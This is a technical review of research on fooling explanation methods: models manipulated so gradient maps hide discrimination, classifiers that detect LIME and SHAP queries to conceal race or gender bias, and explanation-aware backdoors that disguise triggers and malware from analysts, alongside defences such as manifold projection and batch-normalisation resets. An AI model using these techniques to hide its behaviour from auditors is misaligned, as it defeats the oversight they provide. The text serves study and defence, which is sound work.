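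L = Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ Σ ‖h_g̃(x) − hᵗ‖²

Heo's classification loss only rewards correct answers, so the manipulated model may be right about as often as the original but on different images. The new loss compares the two models' outputs on each image, which is closer to the theorem. Anders and colleagues also call their attack stronger because it can reproduce arbitrary target maps. This advantage is smaller than they suggest, because Heo's first penalty also uses a map chosen in advance, though a cruder one of zeros and ones.

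Anders and colleagues trained four-layer networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST, and a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. They then manipulated the networks so that the explanation map for every image would match a target picture of the number 42. On the test images, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the manipulated maps and the target was around 0.8. In the examples shown, a single model produced the 42 for the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, so an auditor could not expose the manipulation by switching between these methods.

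According to the paper, accuracy changed by about 0.2%, but its own detailed results show a larger loss on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% |

The class probabilities also changed more on CIFAR-10, with a mean squared difference of 0.006 to 0.009, compared with about 0.001 on MNIST. Anyone who still had the original model could detect differences of this size, but someone who sees only the manipulated model would probably not find an accuracy of 92% suspicious.

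The experiments show that a network can learn to produce false maps for images it has not seen. They are weaker evidence that it can produce believable ones, because all the images had the same target and a reader who looked at two or three maps would notice that something was wrong. Anders and colleagues mention that an attacker could use different targets for different parts of the data, but they did not test this.

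### Projecting the map onto the data manifold

If the manipulation changes only the directions that lead away from the data, an auditor can remove those directions from the map. Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. The tangent space at x is the flat surface that touches S at x, and it contains all the directions in which one can move slightly from x and remain on S. If P is the projection onto it, the new map is

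ĥ(x) = P h(x)

For the loan applicants, the tangent space is the plane itself. It contains the direction (1, 0, 0), in which only gender changes, and (0, 1, 0.4), in which income rises and taxes rise with it. Projecting onto the plane keeps the gender score of 0.9. For the other two scores, the calculation is

- original model: (0.1 × 1 + 0 × 0.4) / (1² + 0.4²) = 0.1 / 1.16 = 0.086
- manipulated model: (400.1 × 1 − 1000 × 0.4) / (1² + 0.4²) = 0.1 / 1.16 = 0.086

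Multiplying (0, 1, 0.4) by 0.086 and adding the gender score gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models. The discrimination is visible again.

This works for any two models that agree on S, because their slopes along S must also agree. If an auditor knows S exactly, the only way to change the projected map is to change the predictions.

The projected map gives taxes a small score although the original model ignores them. If income and taxes always move together, data from real applicants cannot show which of the two the model uses, and the projection method divides the relevance between them. Similarly, if a bank recorded both gender and a title such as Mr or Ms, a model that used only the title would get a projected map with equal scores for both fields. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably welcome that, but a developer trying to find out which field the model uses would not.

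Auditors do not usually know S, so Anders and colleagues estimate its tangent space in two ways.

- The hyperplane method finds the training images nearest to x and fits a flat surface with d dimensions through them. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they chose d = 30 because 30 directions were enough to reconstruct the images well.
- The autoencoder method trains a network to compress each image into a short code and reconstruct the image from the code. Small changes to the code move the reconstructed image along S. The d directions in which the image responds most strongly serve as the tangent space.

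The hyperplane method needs data that are densely packed around x. In CIFAR-10, the images closest to a given picture often show something else rather than slight variations of it. Anders and colleagues therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each of the ten classes. The procedure took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 GPUs, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They did not attempt ImageNet, which they describe as resource-intensive and challenging.

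After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated models looked very similar, and the 42 was gone. A further experiment tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the model to falsify the projected map directly. On FashionMNIST, the projected maps stayed much further from the target than ordinary maps did, even when the attack put more than twice as much weight on the explanation (γ = 9 instead of 4). As with β-smoothing, the results appear only as plots. The theory predicts this resistance only for an exact projection, so an attacker could still try to exploit errors in the estimate. An attacker who supplies the data used for the estimate would have a further advantage, but the experiments do not test this case.

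### Detecting the queries of LIME and SHAP

Projection can't be applied in the same way to LIME and SHAP, because they have no gradient to project. But the altered inputs they send to the model are often unlike any real record. For example, LIME might send the bank's model a record of an applicant with a gender of −0.63 and taxes higher than income.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that recognises the artificial inputs these methods use to query it. The model combines a biased classifier f, a harmless classifier ψ, and a detector that decides whether an input is real.

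e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real people get the biased decision, but the explanation method mostly queries the harmless classifier and therefore explains that one. This resembles a backdoor, except that the auditor's own software supplies the trigger. To train the detector, Slack and colleagues took real records, made altered copies as LIME or SHAP would, and labelled the two groups. An ordinary random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was enough to separate them.

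The biased classifiers were the most extreme possible, using only race or gender. In the main tests, ψ used a single harmless feature instead. For two datasets this was an invented feature unrelated to race, and for the third it was the loan instalment as a share of income. The table shows how often the manipulation removed race or gender from first place in the explanation, and how often the manipulated model agreed with the biased one on records held back from training.

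| Dataset and hidden feature | Removed from first place, LIME | Removed from first place, SHAP | Agreement with biased model, LIME attack | Agreement with biased model, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit, gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME. For one defendant in COMPAS, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature received a coefficient of magnitude 0.42.

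In the attack on SHAP, the manipulated model disagreed with the biased one in a quarter of cases on Communities and Crime, where each record describes a community instead of a person. This happens when the detector mistakes a real record for an artificial one and the harmless classifier makes the prediction. If the invented feature is 0 or 1 equally often, the two classifiers agree half the time by chance, so the detector must have been wrong about roughly half of the real records. In that case, the manipulated model was considerably less biased than the one it was supposed to hide, and the explanation was partly true.

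SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ combined two invented features. The attack then kept race from ranking first in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads it over several, and race can end up with the largest share.

Slack and colleagues then varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS. They measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of artificial queries the detector catches with the share of flagged queries that are artificial. With a poor detector, both LIME and SHAP still identified race. SHAP began to fail at an F1 score of about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. LIME kept identifying race until the F1 score passed 0.8, then failed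 abruptly.

The attacker also needs to know which method the auditor will use. Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Within each method, the attack was equally effective when the settings changed (the kernel width for LIME and the number of background clusters for SHAP).

### Making the queries harder to detect

One defence is to make the artificial queries look more like real data. Baniecki and Biecek list several ways to do this. One samples SHAP's replacement values from the neighbourhood of the input instead of the whole dataset. Another, by Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, uses models that generate realistic records, and a third fills in missing features with statistical "knockoffs" that preserve the relationships between features. All of them reduce the attack's success in their tests, but, like tangent-space projection,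 they require the auditor to have a good model of the data.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes algorithms that detect the attack by looking for anomalies in the model's answers, then correct the explanation. The algorithms mitigated the attack on several real datasets, and SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its queries are more realistic. The defence needs a collection of realistic samples, which can be expensive, and the auditor may have to spread the queries over time to avoid suspicion. The tests did not include a supplier who deceives the auditor only occasionally, which is harder to detect.

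A simpler proposal is to combine LIME and SHAP. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined explanation resisted the attack until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. But they used detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet built one for the combination. Multiplication may also help an attacker, because the product is zero if either score is zero. For example, reducing race's LIME score to zero removes race from the combined explanation, whatever its SHAP score.

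### Explaining a model from its recorded decisions

The attack depends on artificial queries, so an explanation method that makes none would not activate it. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose such a method. They collect real inputs and the decisions that the model C made on them, and fit a simple formula that has to predict the decision even when some of the features are missing:

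C(x) ≈ F( Σ_{j∈J} f_j(x_j) + G ), for every subset J of the features

Here f_j is a function of feature j alone, G is a constant, and F is the identity for numerical outputs or a sigmoid for yes/no decisions. During fitting, each feature drops out at random so that the formula works with any subset of features. The value f_j(x_j) is the feature's relevance, which indicates how much a person should revise their guess about the model's decision after learning that feature's value.

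Rawal and colleagues repeated the attack by Slack's group on the same three datasets. Across ten comparisons, Rule of Thumb ranked race or gender first for 89.5% to 100% of records. LIME and SHAP did so for at most 4%, except in one case where SHAP reached 35%. Rule of Thumb also needs much less computation on a large model, because by default SHAP makes about 500 extra queries for each explanation and LIME makes 5,000.

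It would also give the original and manipulated loan models the same map, since both make the same decisions about every real applicant. Like the projection, it would divide the relevance of income between income and taxes, although the original model ignores taxes. Rawal and colleagues say that their scores measure how well a feature predicts the decision, not whether it causes the decision. If a lender's model uses only postcode, and postcode is closely related to ethnic origin, ethnic origin will also get a high score.

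The paper calls the method invulnerable to this kind of attack, and the reasoning is sound for models that answer differently only on artificial inputs. But the test used models built to deceive LIME and SHAP, and their biased part was a rule with a single feature, which is the easiest case for a formula that adds up separate features. Such a formula misses effects that features have only in combination. Suppose a lender refuses women who apply for short loans and men who apply for long ones, and all four groups are equally large. Neither gender nor loan length alone then helps predict the decision, so Rule of Thumb would give both a score of zero, although together they determine every decision.

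The paper also shows that explanations can diverge without any attacker. The Markup, a news organisation, investigated whether Amazon favours its own products in search results. Outsiders can't query Amazon's ranking system freely, so the journalists trained a substitute model on collected search results and used SHAP to explain that model. Rawal and colleagues trained several substitutes on the same data, with accuracies between 69% and 72%. All of them relied most on whether Amazon owned the brand, but they differed widely in how much they relied on the other features. In one random forest, brand ownership had 85% of the total importance. In another with the same accuracy, it had 26%, and a column of random noise had 23%.

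Rule of Thumb does not need a substitute model to answer new queries, and it also found that it mattered whether Amazon was the seller. However, it fits its own model to the records, and its results depend on that model's form and on how often features drop out.

### What if the data leave the manifold?

Anders and colleagues assume that real data lie on a surface with few dimensions. They call this a conjecture that researchers expect to hold for a wide range of tasks, and do not test it separately. The projected maps offer some indirect support. Removing the directions that lead away from the estimated surface made the 42 disappear, so most of the manipulation must have been in those directions. CIFAR-10 images, however, are too sparse for the hyperplane method, which also makes it hard to check whether they lie on such a surface.

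A supplier doesn't need this assumption to pass a fixed test. A test set has finitely many points, and around each one the supplier could add a tiny bump to the model's output that is zero at the point itself but has any slope the supplier chooses. All the test predictions would stay the same and all the gradient maps would be false. But a new applicant would almost certainly fall outside these bumps and get the true map. The assumption lets the supplier extend the manipulation to inputs it has never seen.

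At the other extreme, the data might fill the input space. Two models that agree on all the data then agree throughout a solid region, so their gradients agree there too. Here d equals D, and the theorem's bound is 1, which does not restrict the new map. Tables with a few unrelated fields come closer to this case than photographs do. The results by Slack and colleagues are consistent with this, since their attack failed when the detector could not distinguish artificial records from real ones.

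Most real data probably lie near a surface but not exactly on it. In the loan example, a tax allowance or a rounding error would move an applicant off the plane. The manipulated score then changes by the size of the deviation multiplied by 1,000, the number the bank chose. A smaller number would be safer for the bank but would hide less. The table shows the effect on the woman with the highest income if her tax rate is 41% instead of 40%.

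| Multiplier | Weights | Gender's share of the gradient map | Score at 40% tax | Score at 41% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 90% | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.5, −1) | 38% | −0.80 | −0.81 |
| 10 | (0.9, 4.1, −10) | 6% | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 1,000 | (0.9, 400.1, −1000) | 0.06% | −0.80 | −10.80 |

With a multiplier of 1,000, a change of one percentage point in the tax rate would ruin the model. The man with the same income would go from 1.0 to −9.0, and the bank would refuse almost everyone with a high income. With a multiplier of 10, the woman's chance of approval would fall only from 31% to 29%, and gender would make up just 6% of the map. A careful bank could therefore hide the discrimination fairly well with a model that tolerates small irregularities in the data.

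Larger shifts in the input data after deployment are a risk for the supplier, because the original training does not determine how the manipulated model should behave on the new inputs. Its accuracy may drop where the original model's would not have, which could prompt someone to investigate.

They are also a risk for the auditor. Suppose the tax rate begins to vary from person to person and the bank keeps the model with the multiplier of 1,000. Taxes now decide who gets a loan, and the ordinary gradient map, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), is now a fair description of the decisions. An auditor who still projects onto the old plane would get (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) and conclude that gender decides nearly everything. The projection has to be estimated again whenever the data change, which for CIFAR-10 would take another 48 hours of computation.

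## Backdoors that change the prediction and the explanation together

The models that Anders and colleagues manipulated give false maps for every input. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph, and then predicts a class that the attacker has chosen. Ordinary tests miss this because the test data doesn't contain the trigger.

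An explanation map can expose an ordinary backdoor. If the model labels a dog "automobile" because of a white square in the image, a faithful map marks the square as highly relevant. Two defences from 2020 rely on this. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region, pastes it onto clean pictures and checks whether the model's prediction for them changes too. Februus removes the highlighted region and uses a generative network to fill the gap.

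Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger showed in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that an attacker can train a backdoor to control the explanation map as well as the prediction. They published the work in 2023 as *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*.

### One training objective, three attacks

The attacker takes a well-trained model and continues training it on a mixture of clean inputs and inputs with the trigger. The loss for each input x is

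L = (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · distance between h(x) and r_x

where r_x is the map that the attacker wants for x, and λ sets how much the map counts. For clean inputs, the attacker uses the correct label and the original model's map, so that nothing seems to have changed. For inputs with the trigger, the choice of label and map gives three different attacks:

| Attack | Prediction with the trigger | Map with the trigger |
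|---|---|---|
| Forced explanation | Correct class | A fixed map that the attacker chose |
| Red herring | Attacker's class | A map that points away from the trigger |
| Full disguise | Attacker's class | The original model's map for the same input without the trigger |

As in the attacks on inputs, softplus replaces ReLU during training, and the finished model uses ReLU again.

Suppose a corrupt employee adds a backdoor to the lender's model that is triggered when the loan amount ends in 37 cents. With a forced explanation, the model still refuses the applicant from the flagged postcode, but the map attributes the refusal to income. With a red herring, the model approves the loan and the map attributes the approval to a good income. With full disguise, the model approves the loan, but the map still shows the postcode counting heavily against the applicant, which might lead a loan officer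 who reads it to question the approval.

In their survey *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks on explanations by whether the prediction changes and whether the map changes. They call the three types prediction-preserving, dual and explanation-preserving attacks, which correspond to the three rows of the table. Dombrowski and colleagues' altered inputs are prediction-preserving. Zhang's adversarial examples with a normal-looking map are explanation-preserving, so full disguise applies an older idea to backdoors.

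### Results on small images

Noppel and colleagues tested the attacks on a ResNet20 that classified 91.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. They attacked gradient explanations, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which resembles Grad-CAM but weights the network's activations with relevance scores instead of gradients.

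The table shows results for models trained with mean squared error (MSE) as the distance between maps. The forced map was a square. One red herring used a fixed random pattern, meant to suggest that the explanation method had failed, and the other inverted the original map.

| Attack | Method | Accuracy, clean images | Distance from original map, clean images | Prediction with trigger | Distance from target map with trigger |
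|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced square | Gradient | 91.7% | 0.603 | 81.6% correct | 0.120 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.5% | 0.097 | 89.3% correct | 0.043 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 0.114 | 88.9% correct | 0.057 |
| Red herring, random pattern | Gradient | 91.7% | 0.575 | 100% attacker's class | 0.091 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 0.048 | 100% attacker's class | 0.000 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.4% | 0.074 | 100% attacker's class | 0.006 |
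| Red herring, inverted map | Gradient | 91.6% | 0.629 | 100% attacker's class | 1.042 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.1% | 0.101 | 99.7% attacker's class | 1.149 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 91.0% | 0.112 | 99.6% attacker's class | 1.164 |
| Full disguise | Gradient | 91.5% | 0.381 | 99.9% attacker's class | 0.613 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.2% | 0.077 | 100% attacker's class | 0.115 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 0.076 | 99.8% attacker's class | 0.133 |

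Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, so a buyer who tested the model would see nothing unusual. The attack on the prediction almost always succeeded. The attack on the map is harder to judge from the MSE alone, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a dissertation that extends this work, provides a comparison. When the attack targeted only Grad-CAM, the gradient maps of triggered images had an MSE of 2.3 from the target square, compared with 0.12 when the attack targeted the gradient.

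By that standard, the square and the random pattern worked well. The results for the inverted maps are less convincing, with distances above 1 for all three methods. Noppel and colleagues attribute this to the large areas that have to change, and judged by eye that the attack worked for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. Results from models trained with a distance based on structural similarity (SSIM) support that judgment. The SSIM between the resulting map and the inverted one was about 0.76 for Grad-CAM and 0.73 for Relevance-CAM, but about zero for the gradient, so that attack failed.

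The gradient was consistently the hardest method to control. Its maps are scattered dots, which are hard to turn into a solid shape, and even on clean images they differed noticeably from the original maps.

One model can also hold several backdoors. Noppel and colleagues trained models with four triggers (a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross), each of which made its own shape appear in the explanation map. This worked for all three explanation methods with the MSE, but with the SSIM-based distance it failed for the gradient method, where similarity to the target shapes was again close to zero.

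Full disguise defeated SentiNet and Februus, the two defences that look for the trigger in the map. In Noppel's dissertation, the overlap between the trigger and SentiNet's highlighted region was 0.71 for an ordinary backdoor and 0.00 for full disguise. A classifier that used SentiNet's measurements to separate triggered from clean images was right at least 99% of the time for the ordinary backdoor but at most 65% of the time for full disguise, where guessing would give 50%. Februus reduced the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but full disguise still succeeded 99.9% of the time because Februus painted over the wrong part of the image.

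### Hiding malware from an analyst

Full disguise works against these automated defences because they search the map for a trigger without checking whether the map fits the predicted class. It is pointless for malware, since the detector would label a malicious app harmless while the map still showed the analyst the features that make it look malicious. A red herring avoids this contradiction by making the map list harmless features that support the harmless label.

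Noppel and colleagues tested a red herring on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by features such as permissions, system calls and web addresses. Their version had 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps. They trained a small network on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The addresses don't have to exist, because DREBIN's features are extracted without running the app. The target map consisted of the ten most common features of harmless apps.

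| Measure | Original model | Model with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, apps without trigger | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision, apps without trigger | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall, apps without trigger | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| Top ten features shared with the original map, apps without trigger | n/a | 88.3% |
| Malicious apps labelled harmless because of the trigger | n/a | 100% |
| Top ten features shared with the target map, apps with trigger | n/a | 99.9% |

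The original model's recall on apps containing the trigger was 0.702, so the addresses had no effect without the backdoor. Without the trigger, the map for one malicious app listed calls that find the phone's location and run other programs. With the trigger, it listed internet access and the standard entries that let a user start an app. An analyst with time to check only ten features would have found little to investigate.

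The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the model flags. It hardly changed, but both of its parts did. The averages imply that the new model flagged about a third more apps than the original, and that many of the additional alarms were false. This conflicts with Noppel and colleagues' statement that the new model favours harmless classifications. A buyer who checked only the F1 score would miss the extra false alarms.

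### What the attacker must control

The attacker needs to control the model's training and, later, some of its inputs. The experiments assume complete control of training, because the attacker has to add the map to the loss. Many ordinary backdoors can be planted by adding a few bad records to someone else's training data, but Noppel and Wressnegger call it an open question whether this can also falsify explanations effectively.

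Full control of training is a strong assumption, but several ordinary arrangements could give an attacker that control. A company may pay an outside service to train its model, or download or buy a finished one. An intruder could also replace a model already in use if the new one has the architecture the surrounding software expects. These experiments show what a dishonest supplier could do, but they do not measure how often this happens in practice.

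An attacker who writes the malicious app or puts a sticker on a traffic sign can add the trigger easily and in almost no time. Altering each input to falsify its explanation map is much slower. Noppel measured about 90 seconds for ten images with Grad-CAM on an ordinary graphics card.

The attacker also has to know which explanation method the victim will use. An attack on the gradient did not carry over to Grad-CAM or Relevance-CAM, although attacks on those two partly carried over to each other. A victim could therefore compare several methods or choose one at random. Noppel then trained a model to manipulate all three explanations at once, and the backdoor still changed the prediction every time. But an attacker can't include every method, and this test covered only three white-box methods.

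Noppel's dissertation also describes a composite attack that needs less control over training. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning the training data, and later alters each triggered input so that the map looks normal. The attacker doesn't have to change the loss, but does have to compute a new alteration for every input.

### Removing the backdoor after delivery

Smoothing helped against altered inputs but does little against these backdoors. Noppel averaged the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does, and this moved the red-herring map only slightly away from its target. When the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training, even that benefit disappeared. Adding noise to the inputs to destroy the trigger also failed, because clean accuracy began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the backdoor kept working until about 2.5.

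Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, change the model itself. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range. In each channel, it turns a value z into

a · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance recorded during training, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a and b are learned numbers. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked models with their originals and concluded that a and b store part of the attack. Their defence drops a and b and recomputes μ and σ² from the batch of images the network is processing, which requires no further training.

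These are their results on CIFAR-10. The distances use a different scale from those in the earlier table.

| Attack | Method | Success rate, before → after | Accuracy on triggered images, before → after | Distance from original map, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red herring | Gradient | 100% → 4% | 10% → 75% | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| | Grad-CAM | 100% → 1% | 10% → 84% | 0.35 → 0.04 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 10% → 85% | 0.30 → 0.02 |
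| Full disguise | Gradient | 100% → 3% | 10% → 41% | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| | Grad-CAM | 100% → 0% | 10% → 83% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| | Relevance-CAM | 100% → 1% | 10% → 89% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the defence nearly eliminated the backdoor and restored most of the accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, it also reduced the error in the maps by 91% across the three attacks. That reduction can't apply to full disguise, where the map was nearly correct before the defence and slightly worse after it.

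The gradient results are much weaker. On a dataset of German traffic signs, 57% of the full-disguise attacks on the gradient still succeeded, and accuracy on triggered images was only 25%. In the forced-explanation attack on the same data, the defence lowered accuracy on triggered images from 80% to 10%. Kadir and colleagues attribute the poor maps to the instability of gradient explanations, but this doesn't explain why the classifier's predictions got worse.

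The defence works best with more than five images in a batch. Because the mean and variance depend on the whole batch, the same image can get a different map when the other images in the batch change. The defence cannot be used on a model without batch normalisation, because there is nothing to replace, and the attacks succeeded on such models too.

Kadir and colleagues considered attackers who leave the batch normalisation unchanged and hide the backdoor in the other weights. In their tests, this reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, which any buyer would notice. They did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to work under both kinds of normalisation.

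### Why a steady map is not enough

Most defences against altered inputs try to keep the map steady. Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the word "robustness" for several different requirements, and arranged these from strict to weak. A typical one says that for any two inputs x and x̃,

if both get the same class and d(x, x̃) ≤ δ, then the distance between their maps is at most ε

A stricter version limits the distance between the maps to a constant K times the distance between the inputs. It implies the first version whenever ε is at least Kδ.

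Neither version prevents full disguise. The first applies only when the class stays the same, and the trigger changes it. The second drops that condition, so it requires similar maps for the dog with and without the white square, which is what the attacker wants. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that robustness requirements may conflict when attackers have different aims. A defender wants the map to stay the same when an attacker alters inputs to change it, but under full disguise needs the map to change as soon as the model has a new reason for its prediction.

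## The Braunschweig criteria for explanation methods in security tasks

A malware analyst needs more from an explanation than stability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019, revised 2020), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues set out six criteria for choosing an explanation method. Most of the researchers worked at the Technical University of Braunschweig. One of them, Christian Wressnegger, later worked on the explanation-aware backdoors.

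Researchers had developed most explanation methods for photographs, and it was unclear whether these methods would suit security tasks. A person can take in the saliency map of a photograph at a glance, but an Android app can contain 520,000 instructions, and no analyst can check a score for each. Many methods also work only on certain networks. Grad-CAM, for instance, needs a convolutional layer at the end of the network, and security systems rarely have one. Attackers may also submit unusual inputs to mislead the explanation method, make it fail or slow it down.

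The choice of method would hardly matter if all methods gave the same answer. To check this, Warnecke and colleagues took the k most relevant features according to two methods, Tᵢ and Tⱼ, and calculated the share they had in common:

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k

The six methods studied often disagreed. For a system that looks for security flaws in source code, each method gave a different list of the ten most important features.

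### The six definitions

Two of the criteria, descriptive accuracy and sparsity, apply to explanations in any field.

Descriptive accuracy tests whether the prediction depends on the features with the highest scores. The tester sets the k most relevant features of an input x to zero and records the score that the network f still gives to the original class c:

DA_k(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c

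Here the features are numbered by relevance. With a good explanation, this value falls quickly as k grows, so lower is better despite the name.

The paper's example is a short C++ program that reserves a 50-character buffer, fills a second buffer with 100 characters, and copies all 100 into the first. Integrated Gradients highlights the call that fills the second buffer. LIME highlights the call that copies the data and marks the filling call as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, because the overflow happens during the copying. Descriptive accuracy, however, depends on which of the two calls the network relied on.

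Sparsity measures how few features the explanation marks as relevant. The tester scales the scores to lie between −1 and 1, makes a normalised histogram h of them, and calculates the "mass around zero":

MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(x) dx, for r from 0 to 1

This is the share of scores within r of zero. The area under the whole curve equals 1 minus the average size of the scaled scores, so an area close to 1 means almost all features have a score near zero. For an app from the GoldDream malware family, LRP gave only 14 features a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA, a method designed for security, gave 2,048 features a score above that threshold.

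Warnecke and colleagues then define four criteria for security.

- An explanation method is complete if it can produce a non-degenerate explanation for every possible input. (This has nothing to do with the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.) For one harmless Android app, the gradient method pointed to the touchscreen, the app launcher and internet access, but SHAP returned only zeros.
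- It is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation, which means that IS(i, j) > 1 − ε for any two runs i and j and a small ε. LEMNA failed this on a PDF file, where some of the most relevant features in the first run had very little relevance in the second.
- It is efficient if it does not delay an expert's usual work. There is no fixed time limit. The counterexample is again LEMNA, which took about an hour to explain the largest Android app.
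- It is robust if an adversarial perturbation cannot decouple the scores from the prediction. The examples here are the attacks of Zhang's and Dombrowski's groups on inputs and of Slack's group on LIME and SHAP.

### Six methods on four systems

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published security systems and trained them on existing data.

| System | Task | Input | Network | Data | Accuracy |
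|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Permissions, calls to Android's built-in functions, web addresses and similar features | Fully connected | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF malware | 135 features of the document | Fully connected | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | Raw bytecode instructions | Convolutional | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Flaws in C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | Recurrent | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

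The Braunschweig researchers compared three white-box methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP) with three black-box methods (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA). LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of several linear models. It also favours similar scores for neighbouring features, which suits sequences such as code but makes its maps dense.

In each cell of the next table, the first number is the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, where lower is better. The second is the area under the sparsity curve, where higher is better.

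| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 / 0.757 | 0.257 / 0.752 | 0.919 / 0.833 | 0.571 / 0.745 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 / 0.681 | 0.405 / 0.727 | 0.983 / 0.625 | 0.764 / 0.416 |
| SHAP | 0.891 / 0.783 | 0.565 / 0.716 | 0.966 / 0.713 | 0.869 / 0.813 |
| Gradient | 0.472 / 0.846 | 0.213 / 0.856 | 0.858 / 0.949 | 0.856 / 0.816 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 / 0.847 | 0.206 / 0.858 | 0.499 / 0.999 | 0.574 / 0.839 |
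| LRP | 0.474 / 0.846 | 0.213 / 0.856 | 0.504 / 0.964 | 0.625 / 0.827 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did well throughout. Their advantage was clearest on DAMD, where removing the features chosen by any other method had little effect on the prediction. The plain gradient matched them on the two systems with fully connected networks but not on the other two. On VulDeePecker, LIME's average descriptive accuracy was marginally higher than that of Integrated Gradients, even though the two methods contradict each other in the buffer example.

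The black-box methods did worse on completeness and stability. They make altered copies of an input by setting random features to zero, and if almost every copy gets the same label, they cannot fit an explanation. This happens mainly with harmless files, because removing features rarely makes them look malicious, while a malicious file can look harmless once the few features that make it malicious are removed. Warnecke and colleagues counted an input as unexplained if fewer than 5% of its altered copies changed class.

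| System | Inputs left unexplained | Overlap between runs, LIME | Overlap, LEMNA | Overlap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 66.3% | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 |
| Mimicus+ | 14.2% | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 |
| DAMD | 44.9% | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker | 7.1% | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 |

The first column is an estimate, since the 5% threshold is only a rule of thumb that was enough "in some cases". The paper gives three figures for the share of harmless Drebin+ apps that pass the threshold: 24.2%, 31% and 32.6%. By any of these figures, the black-box methods could not properly explain about two thirds or more of the harmless apps.

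The overlap is the average over three runs, for the top 10 features (top 50 for DAMD). LIME's overlap of 0.040 on DAMD means that two runs shared, on average, two of their top 50 instructions. The white-box methods scored 1.000 on every dataset. According to the text, this is at least 2.5 times the overlap of the black-box methods on every dataset, but LIME's overlap of 0.480 on Drebin+ makes the factor 2.1 there.

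Part of this instability probably comes from the small number of queries. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME 500 altered copies per input, a tenth of the default of 5,000 that Rawal's group reports. 500 copies cannot determine a separate score for each of several hundred thousand instructions. More copies would presumably help, but they would take more time.

These are the average run times per input in seconds, on an ordinary processor:

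| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
| LEMNA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 690 | 6.1 |
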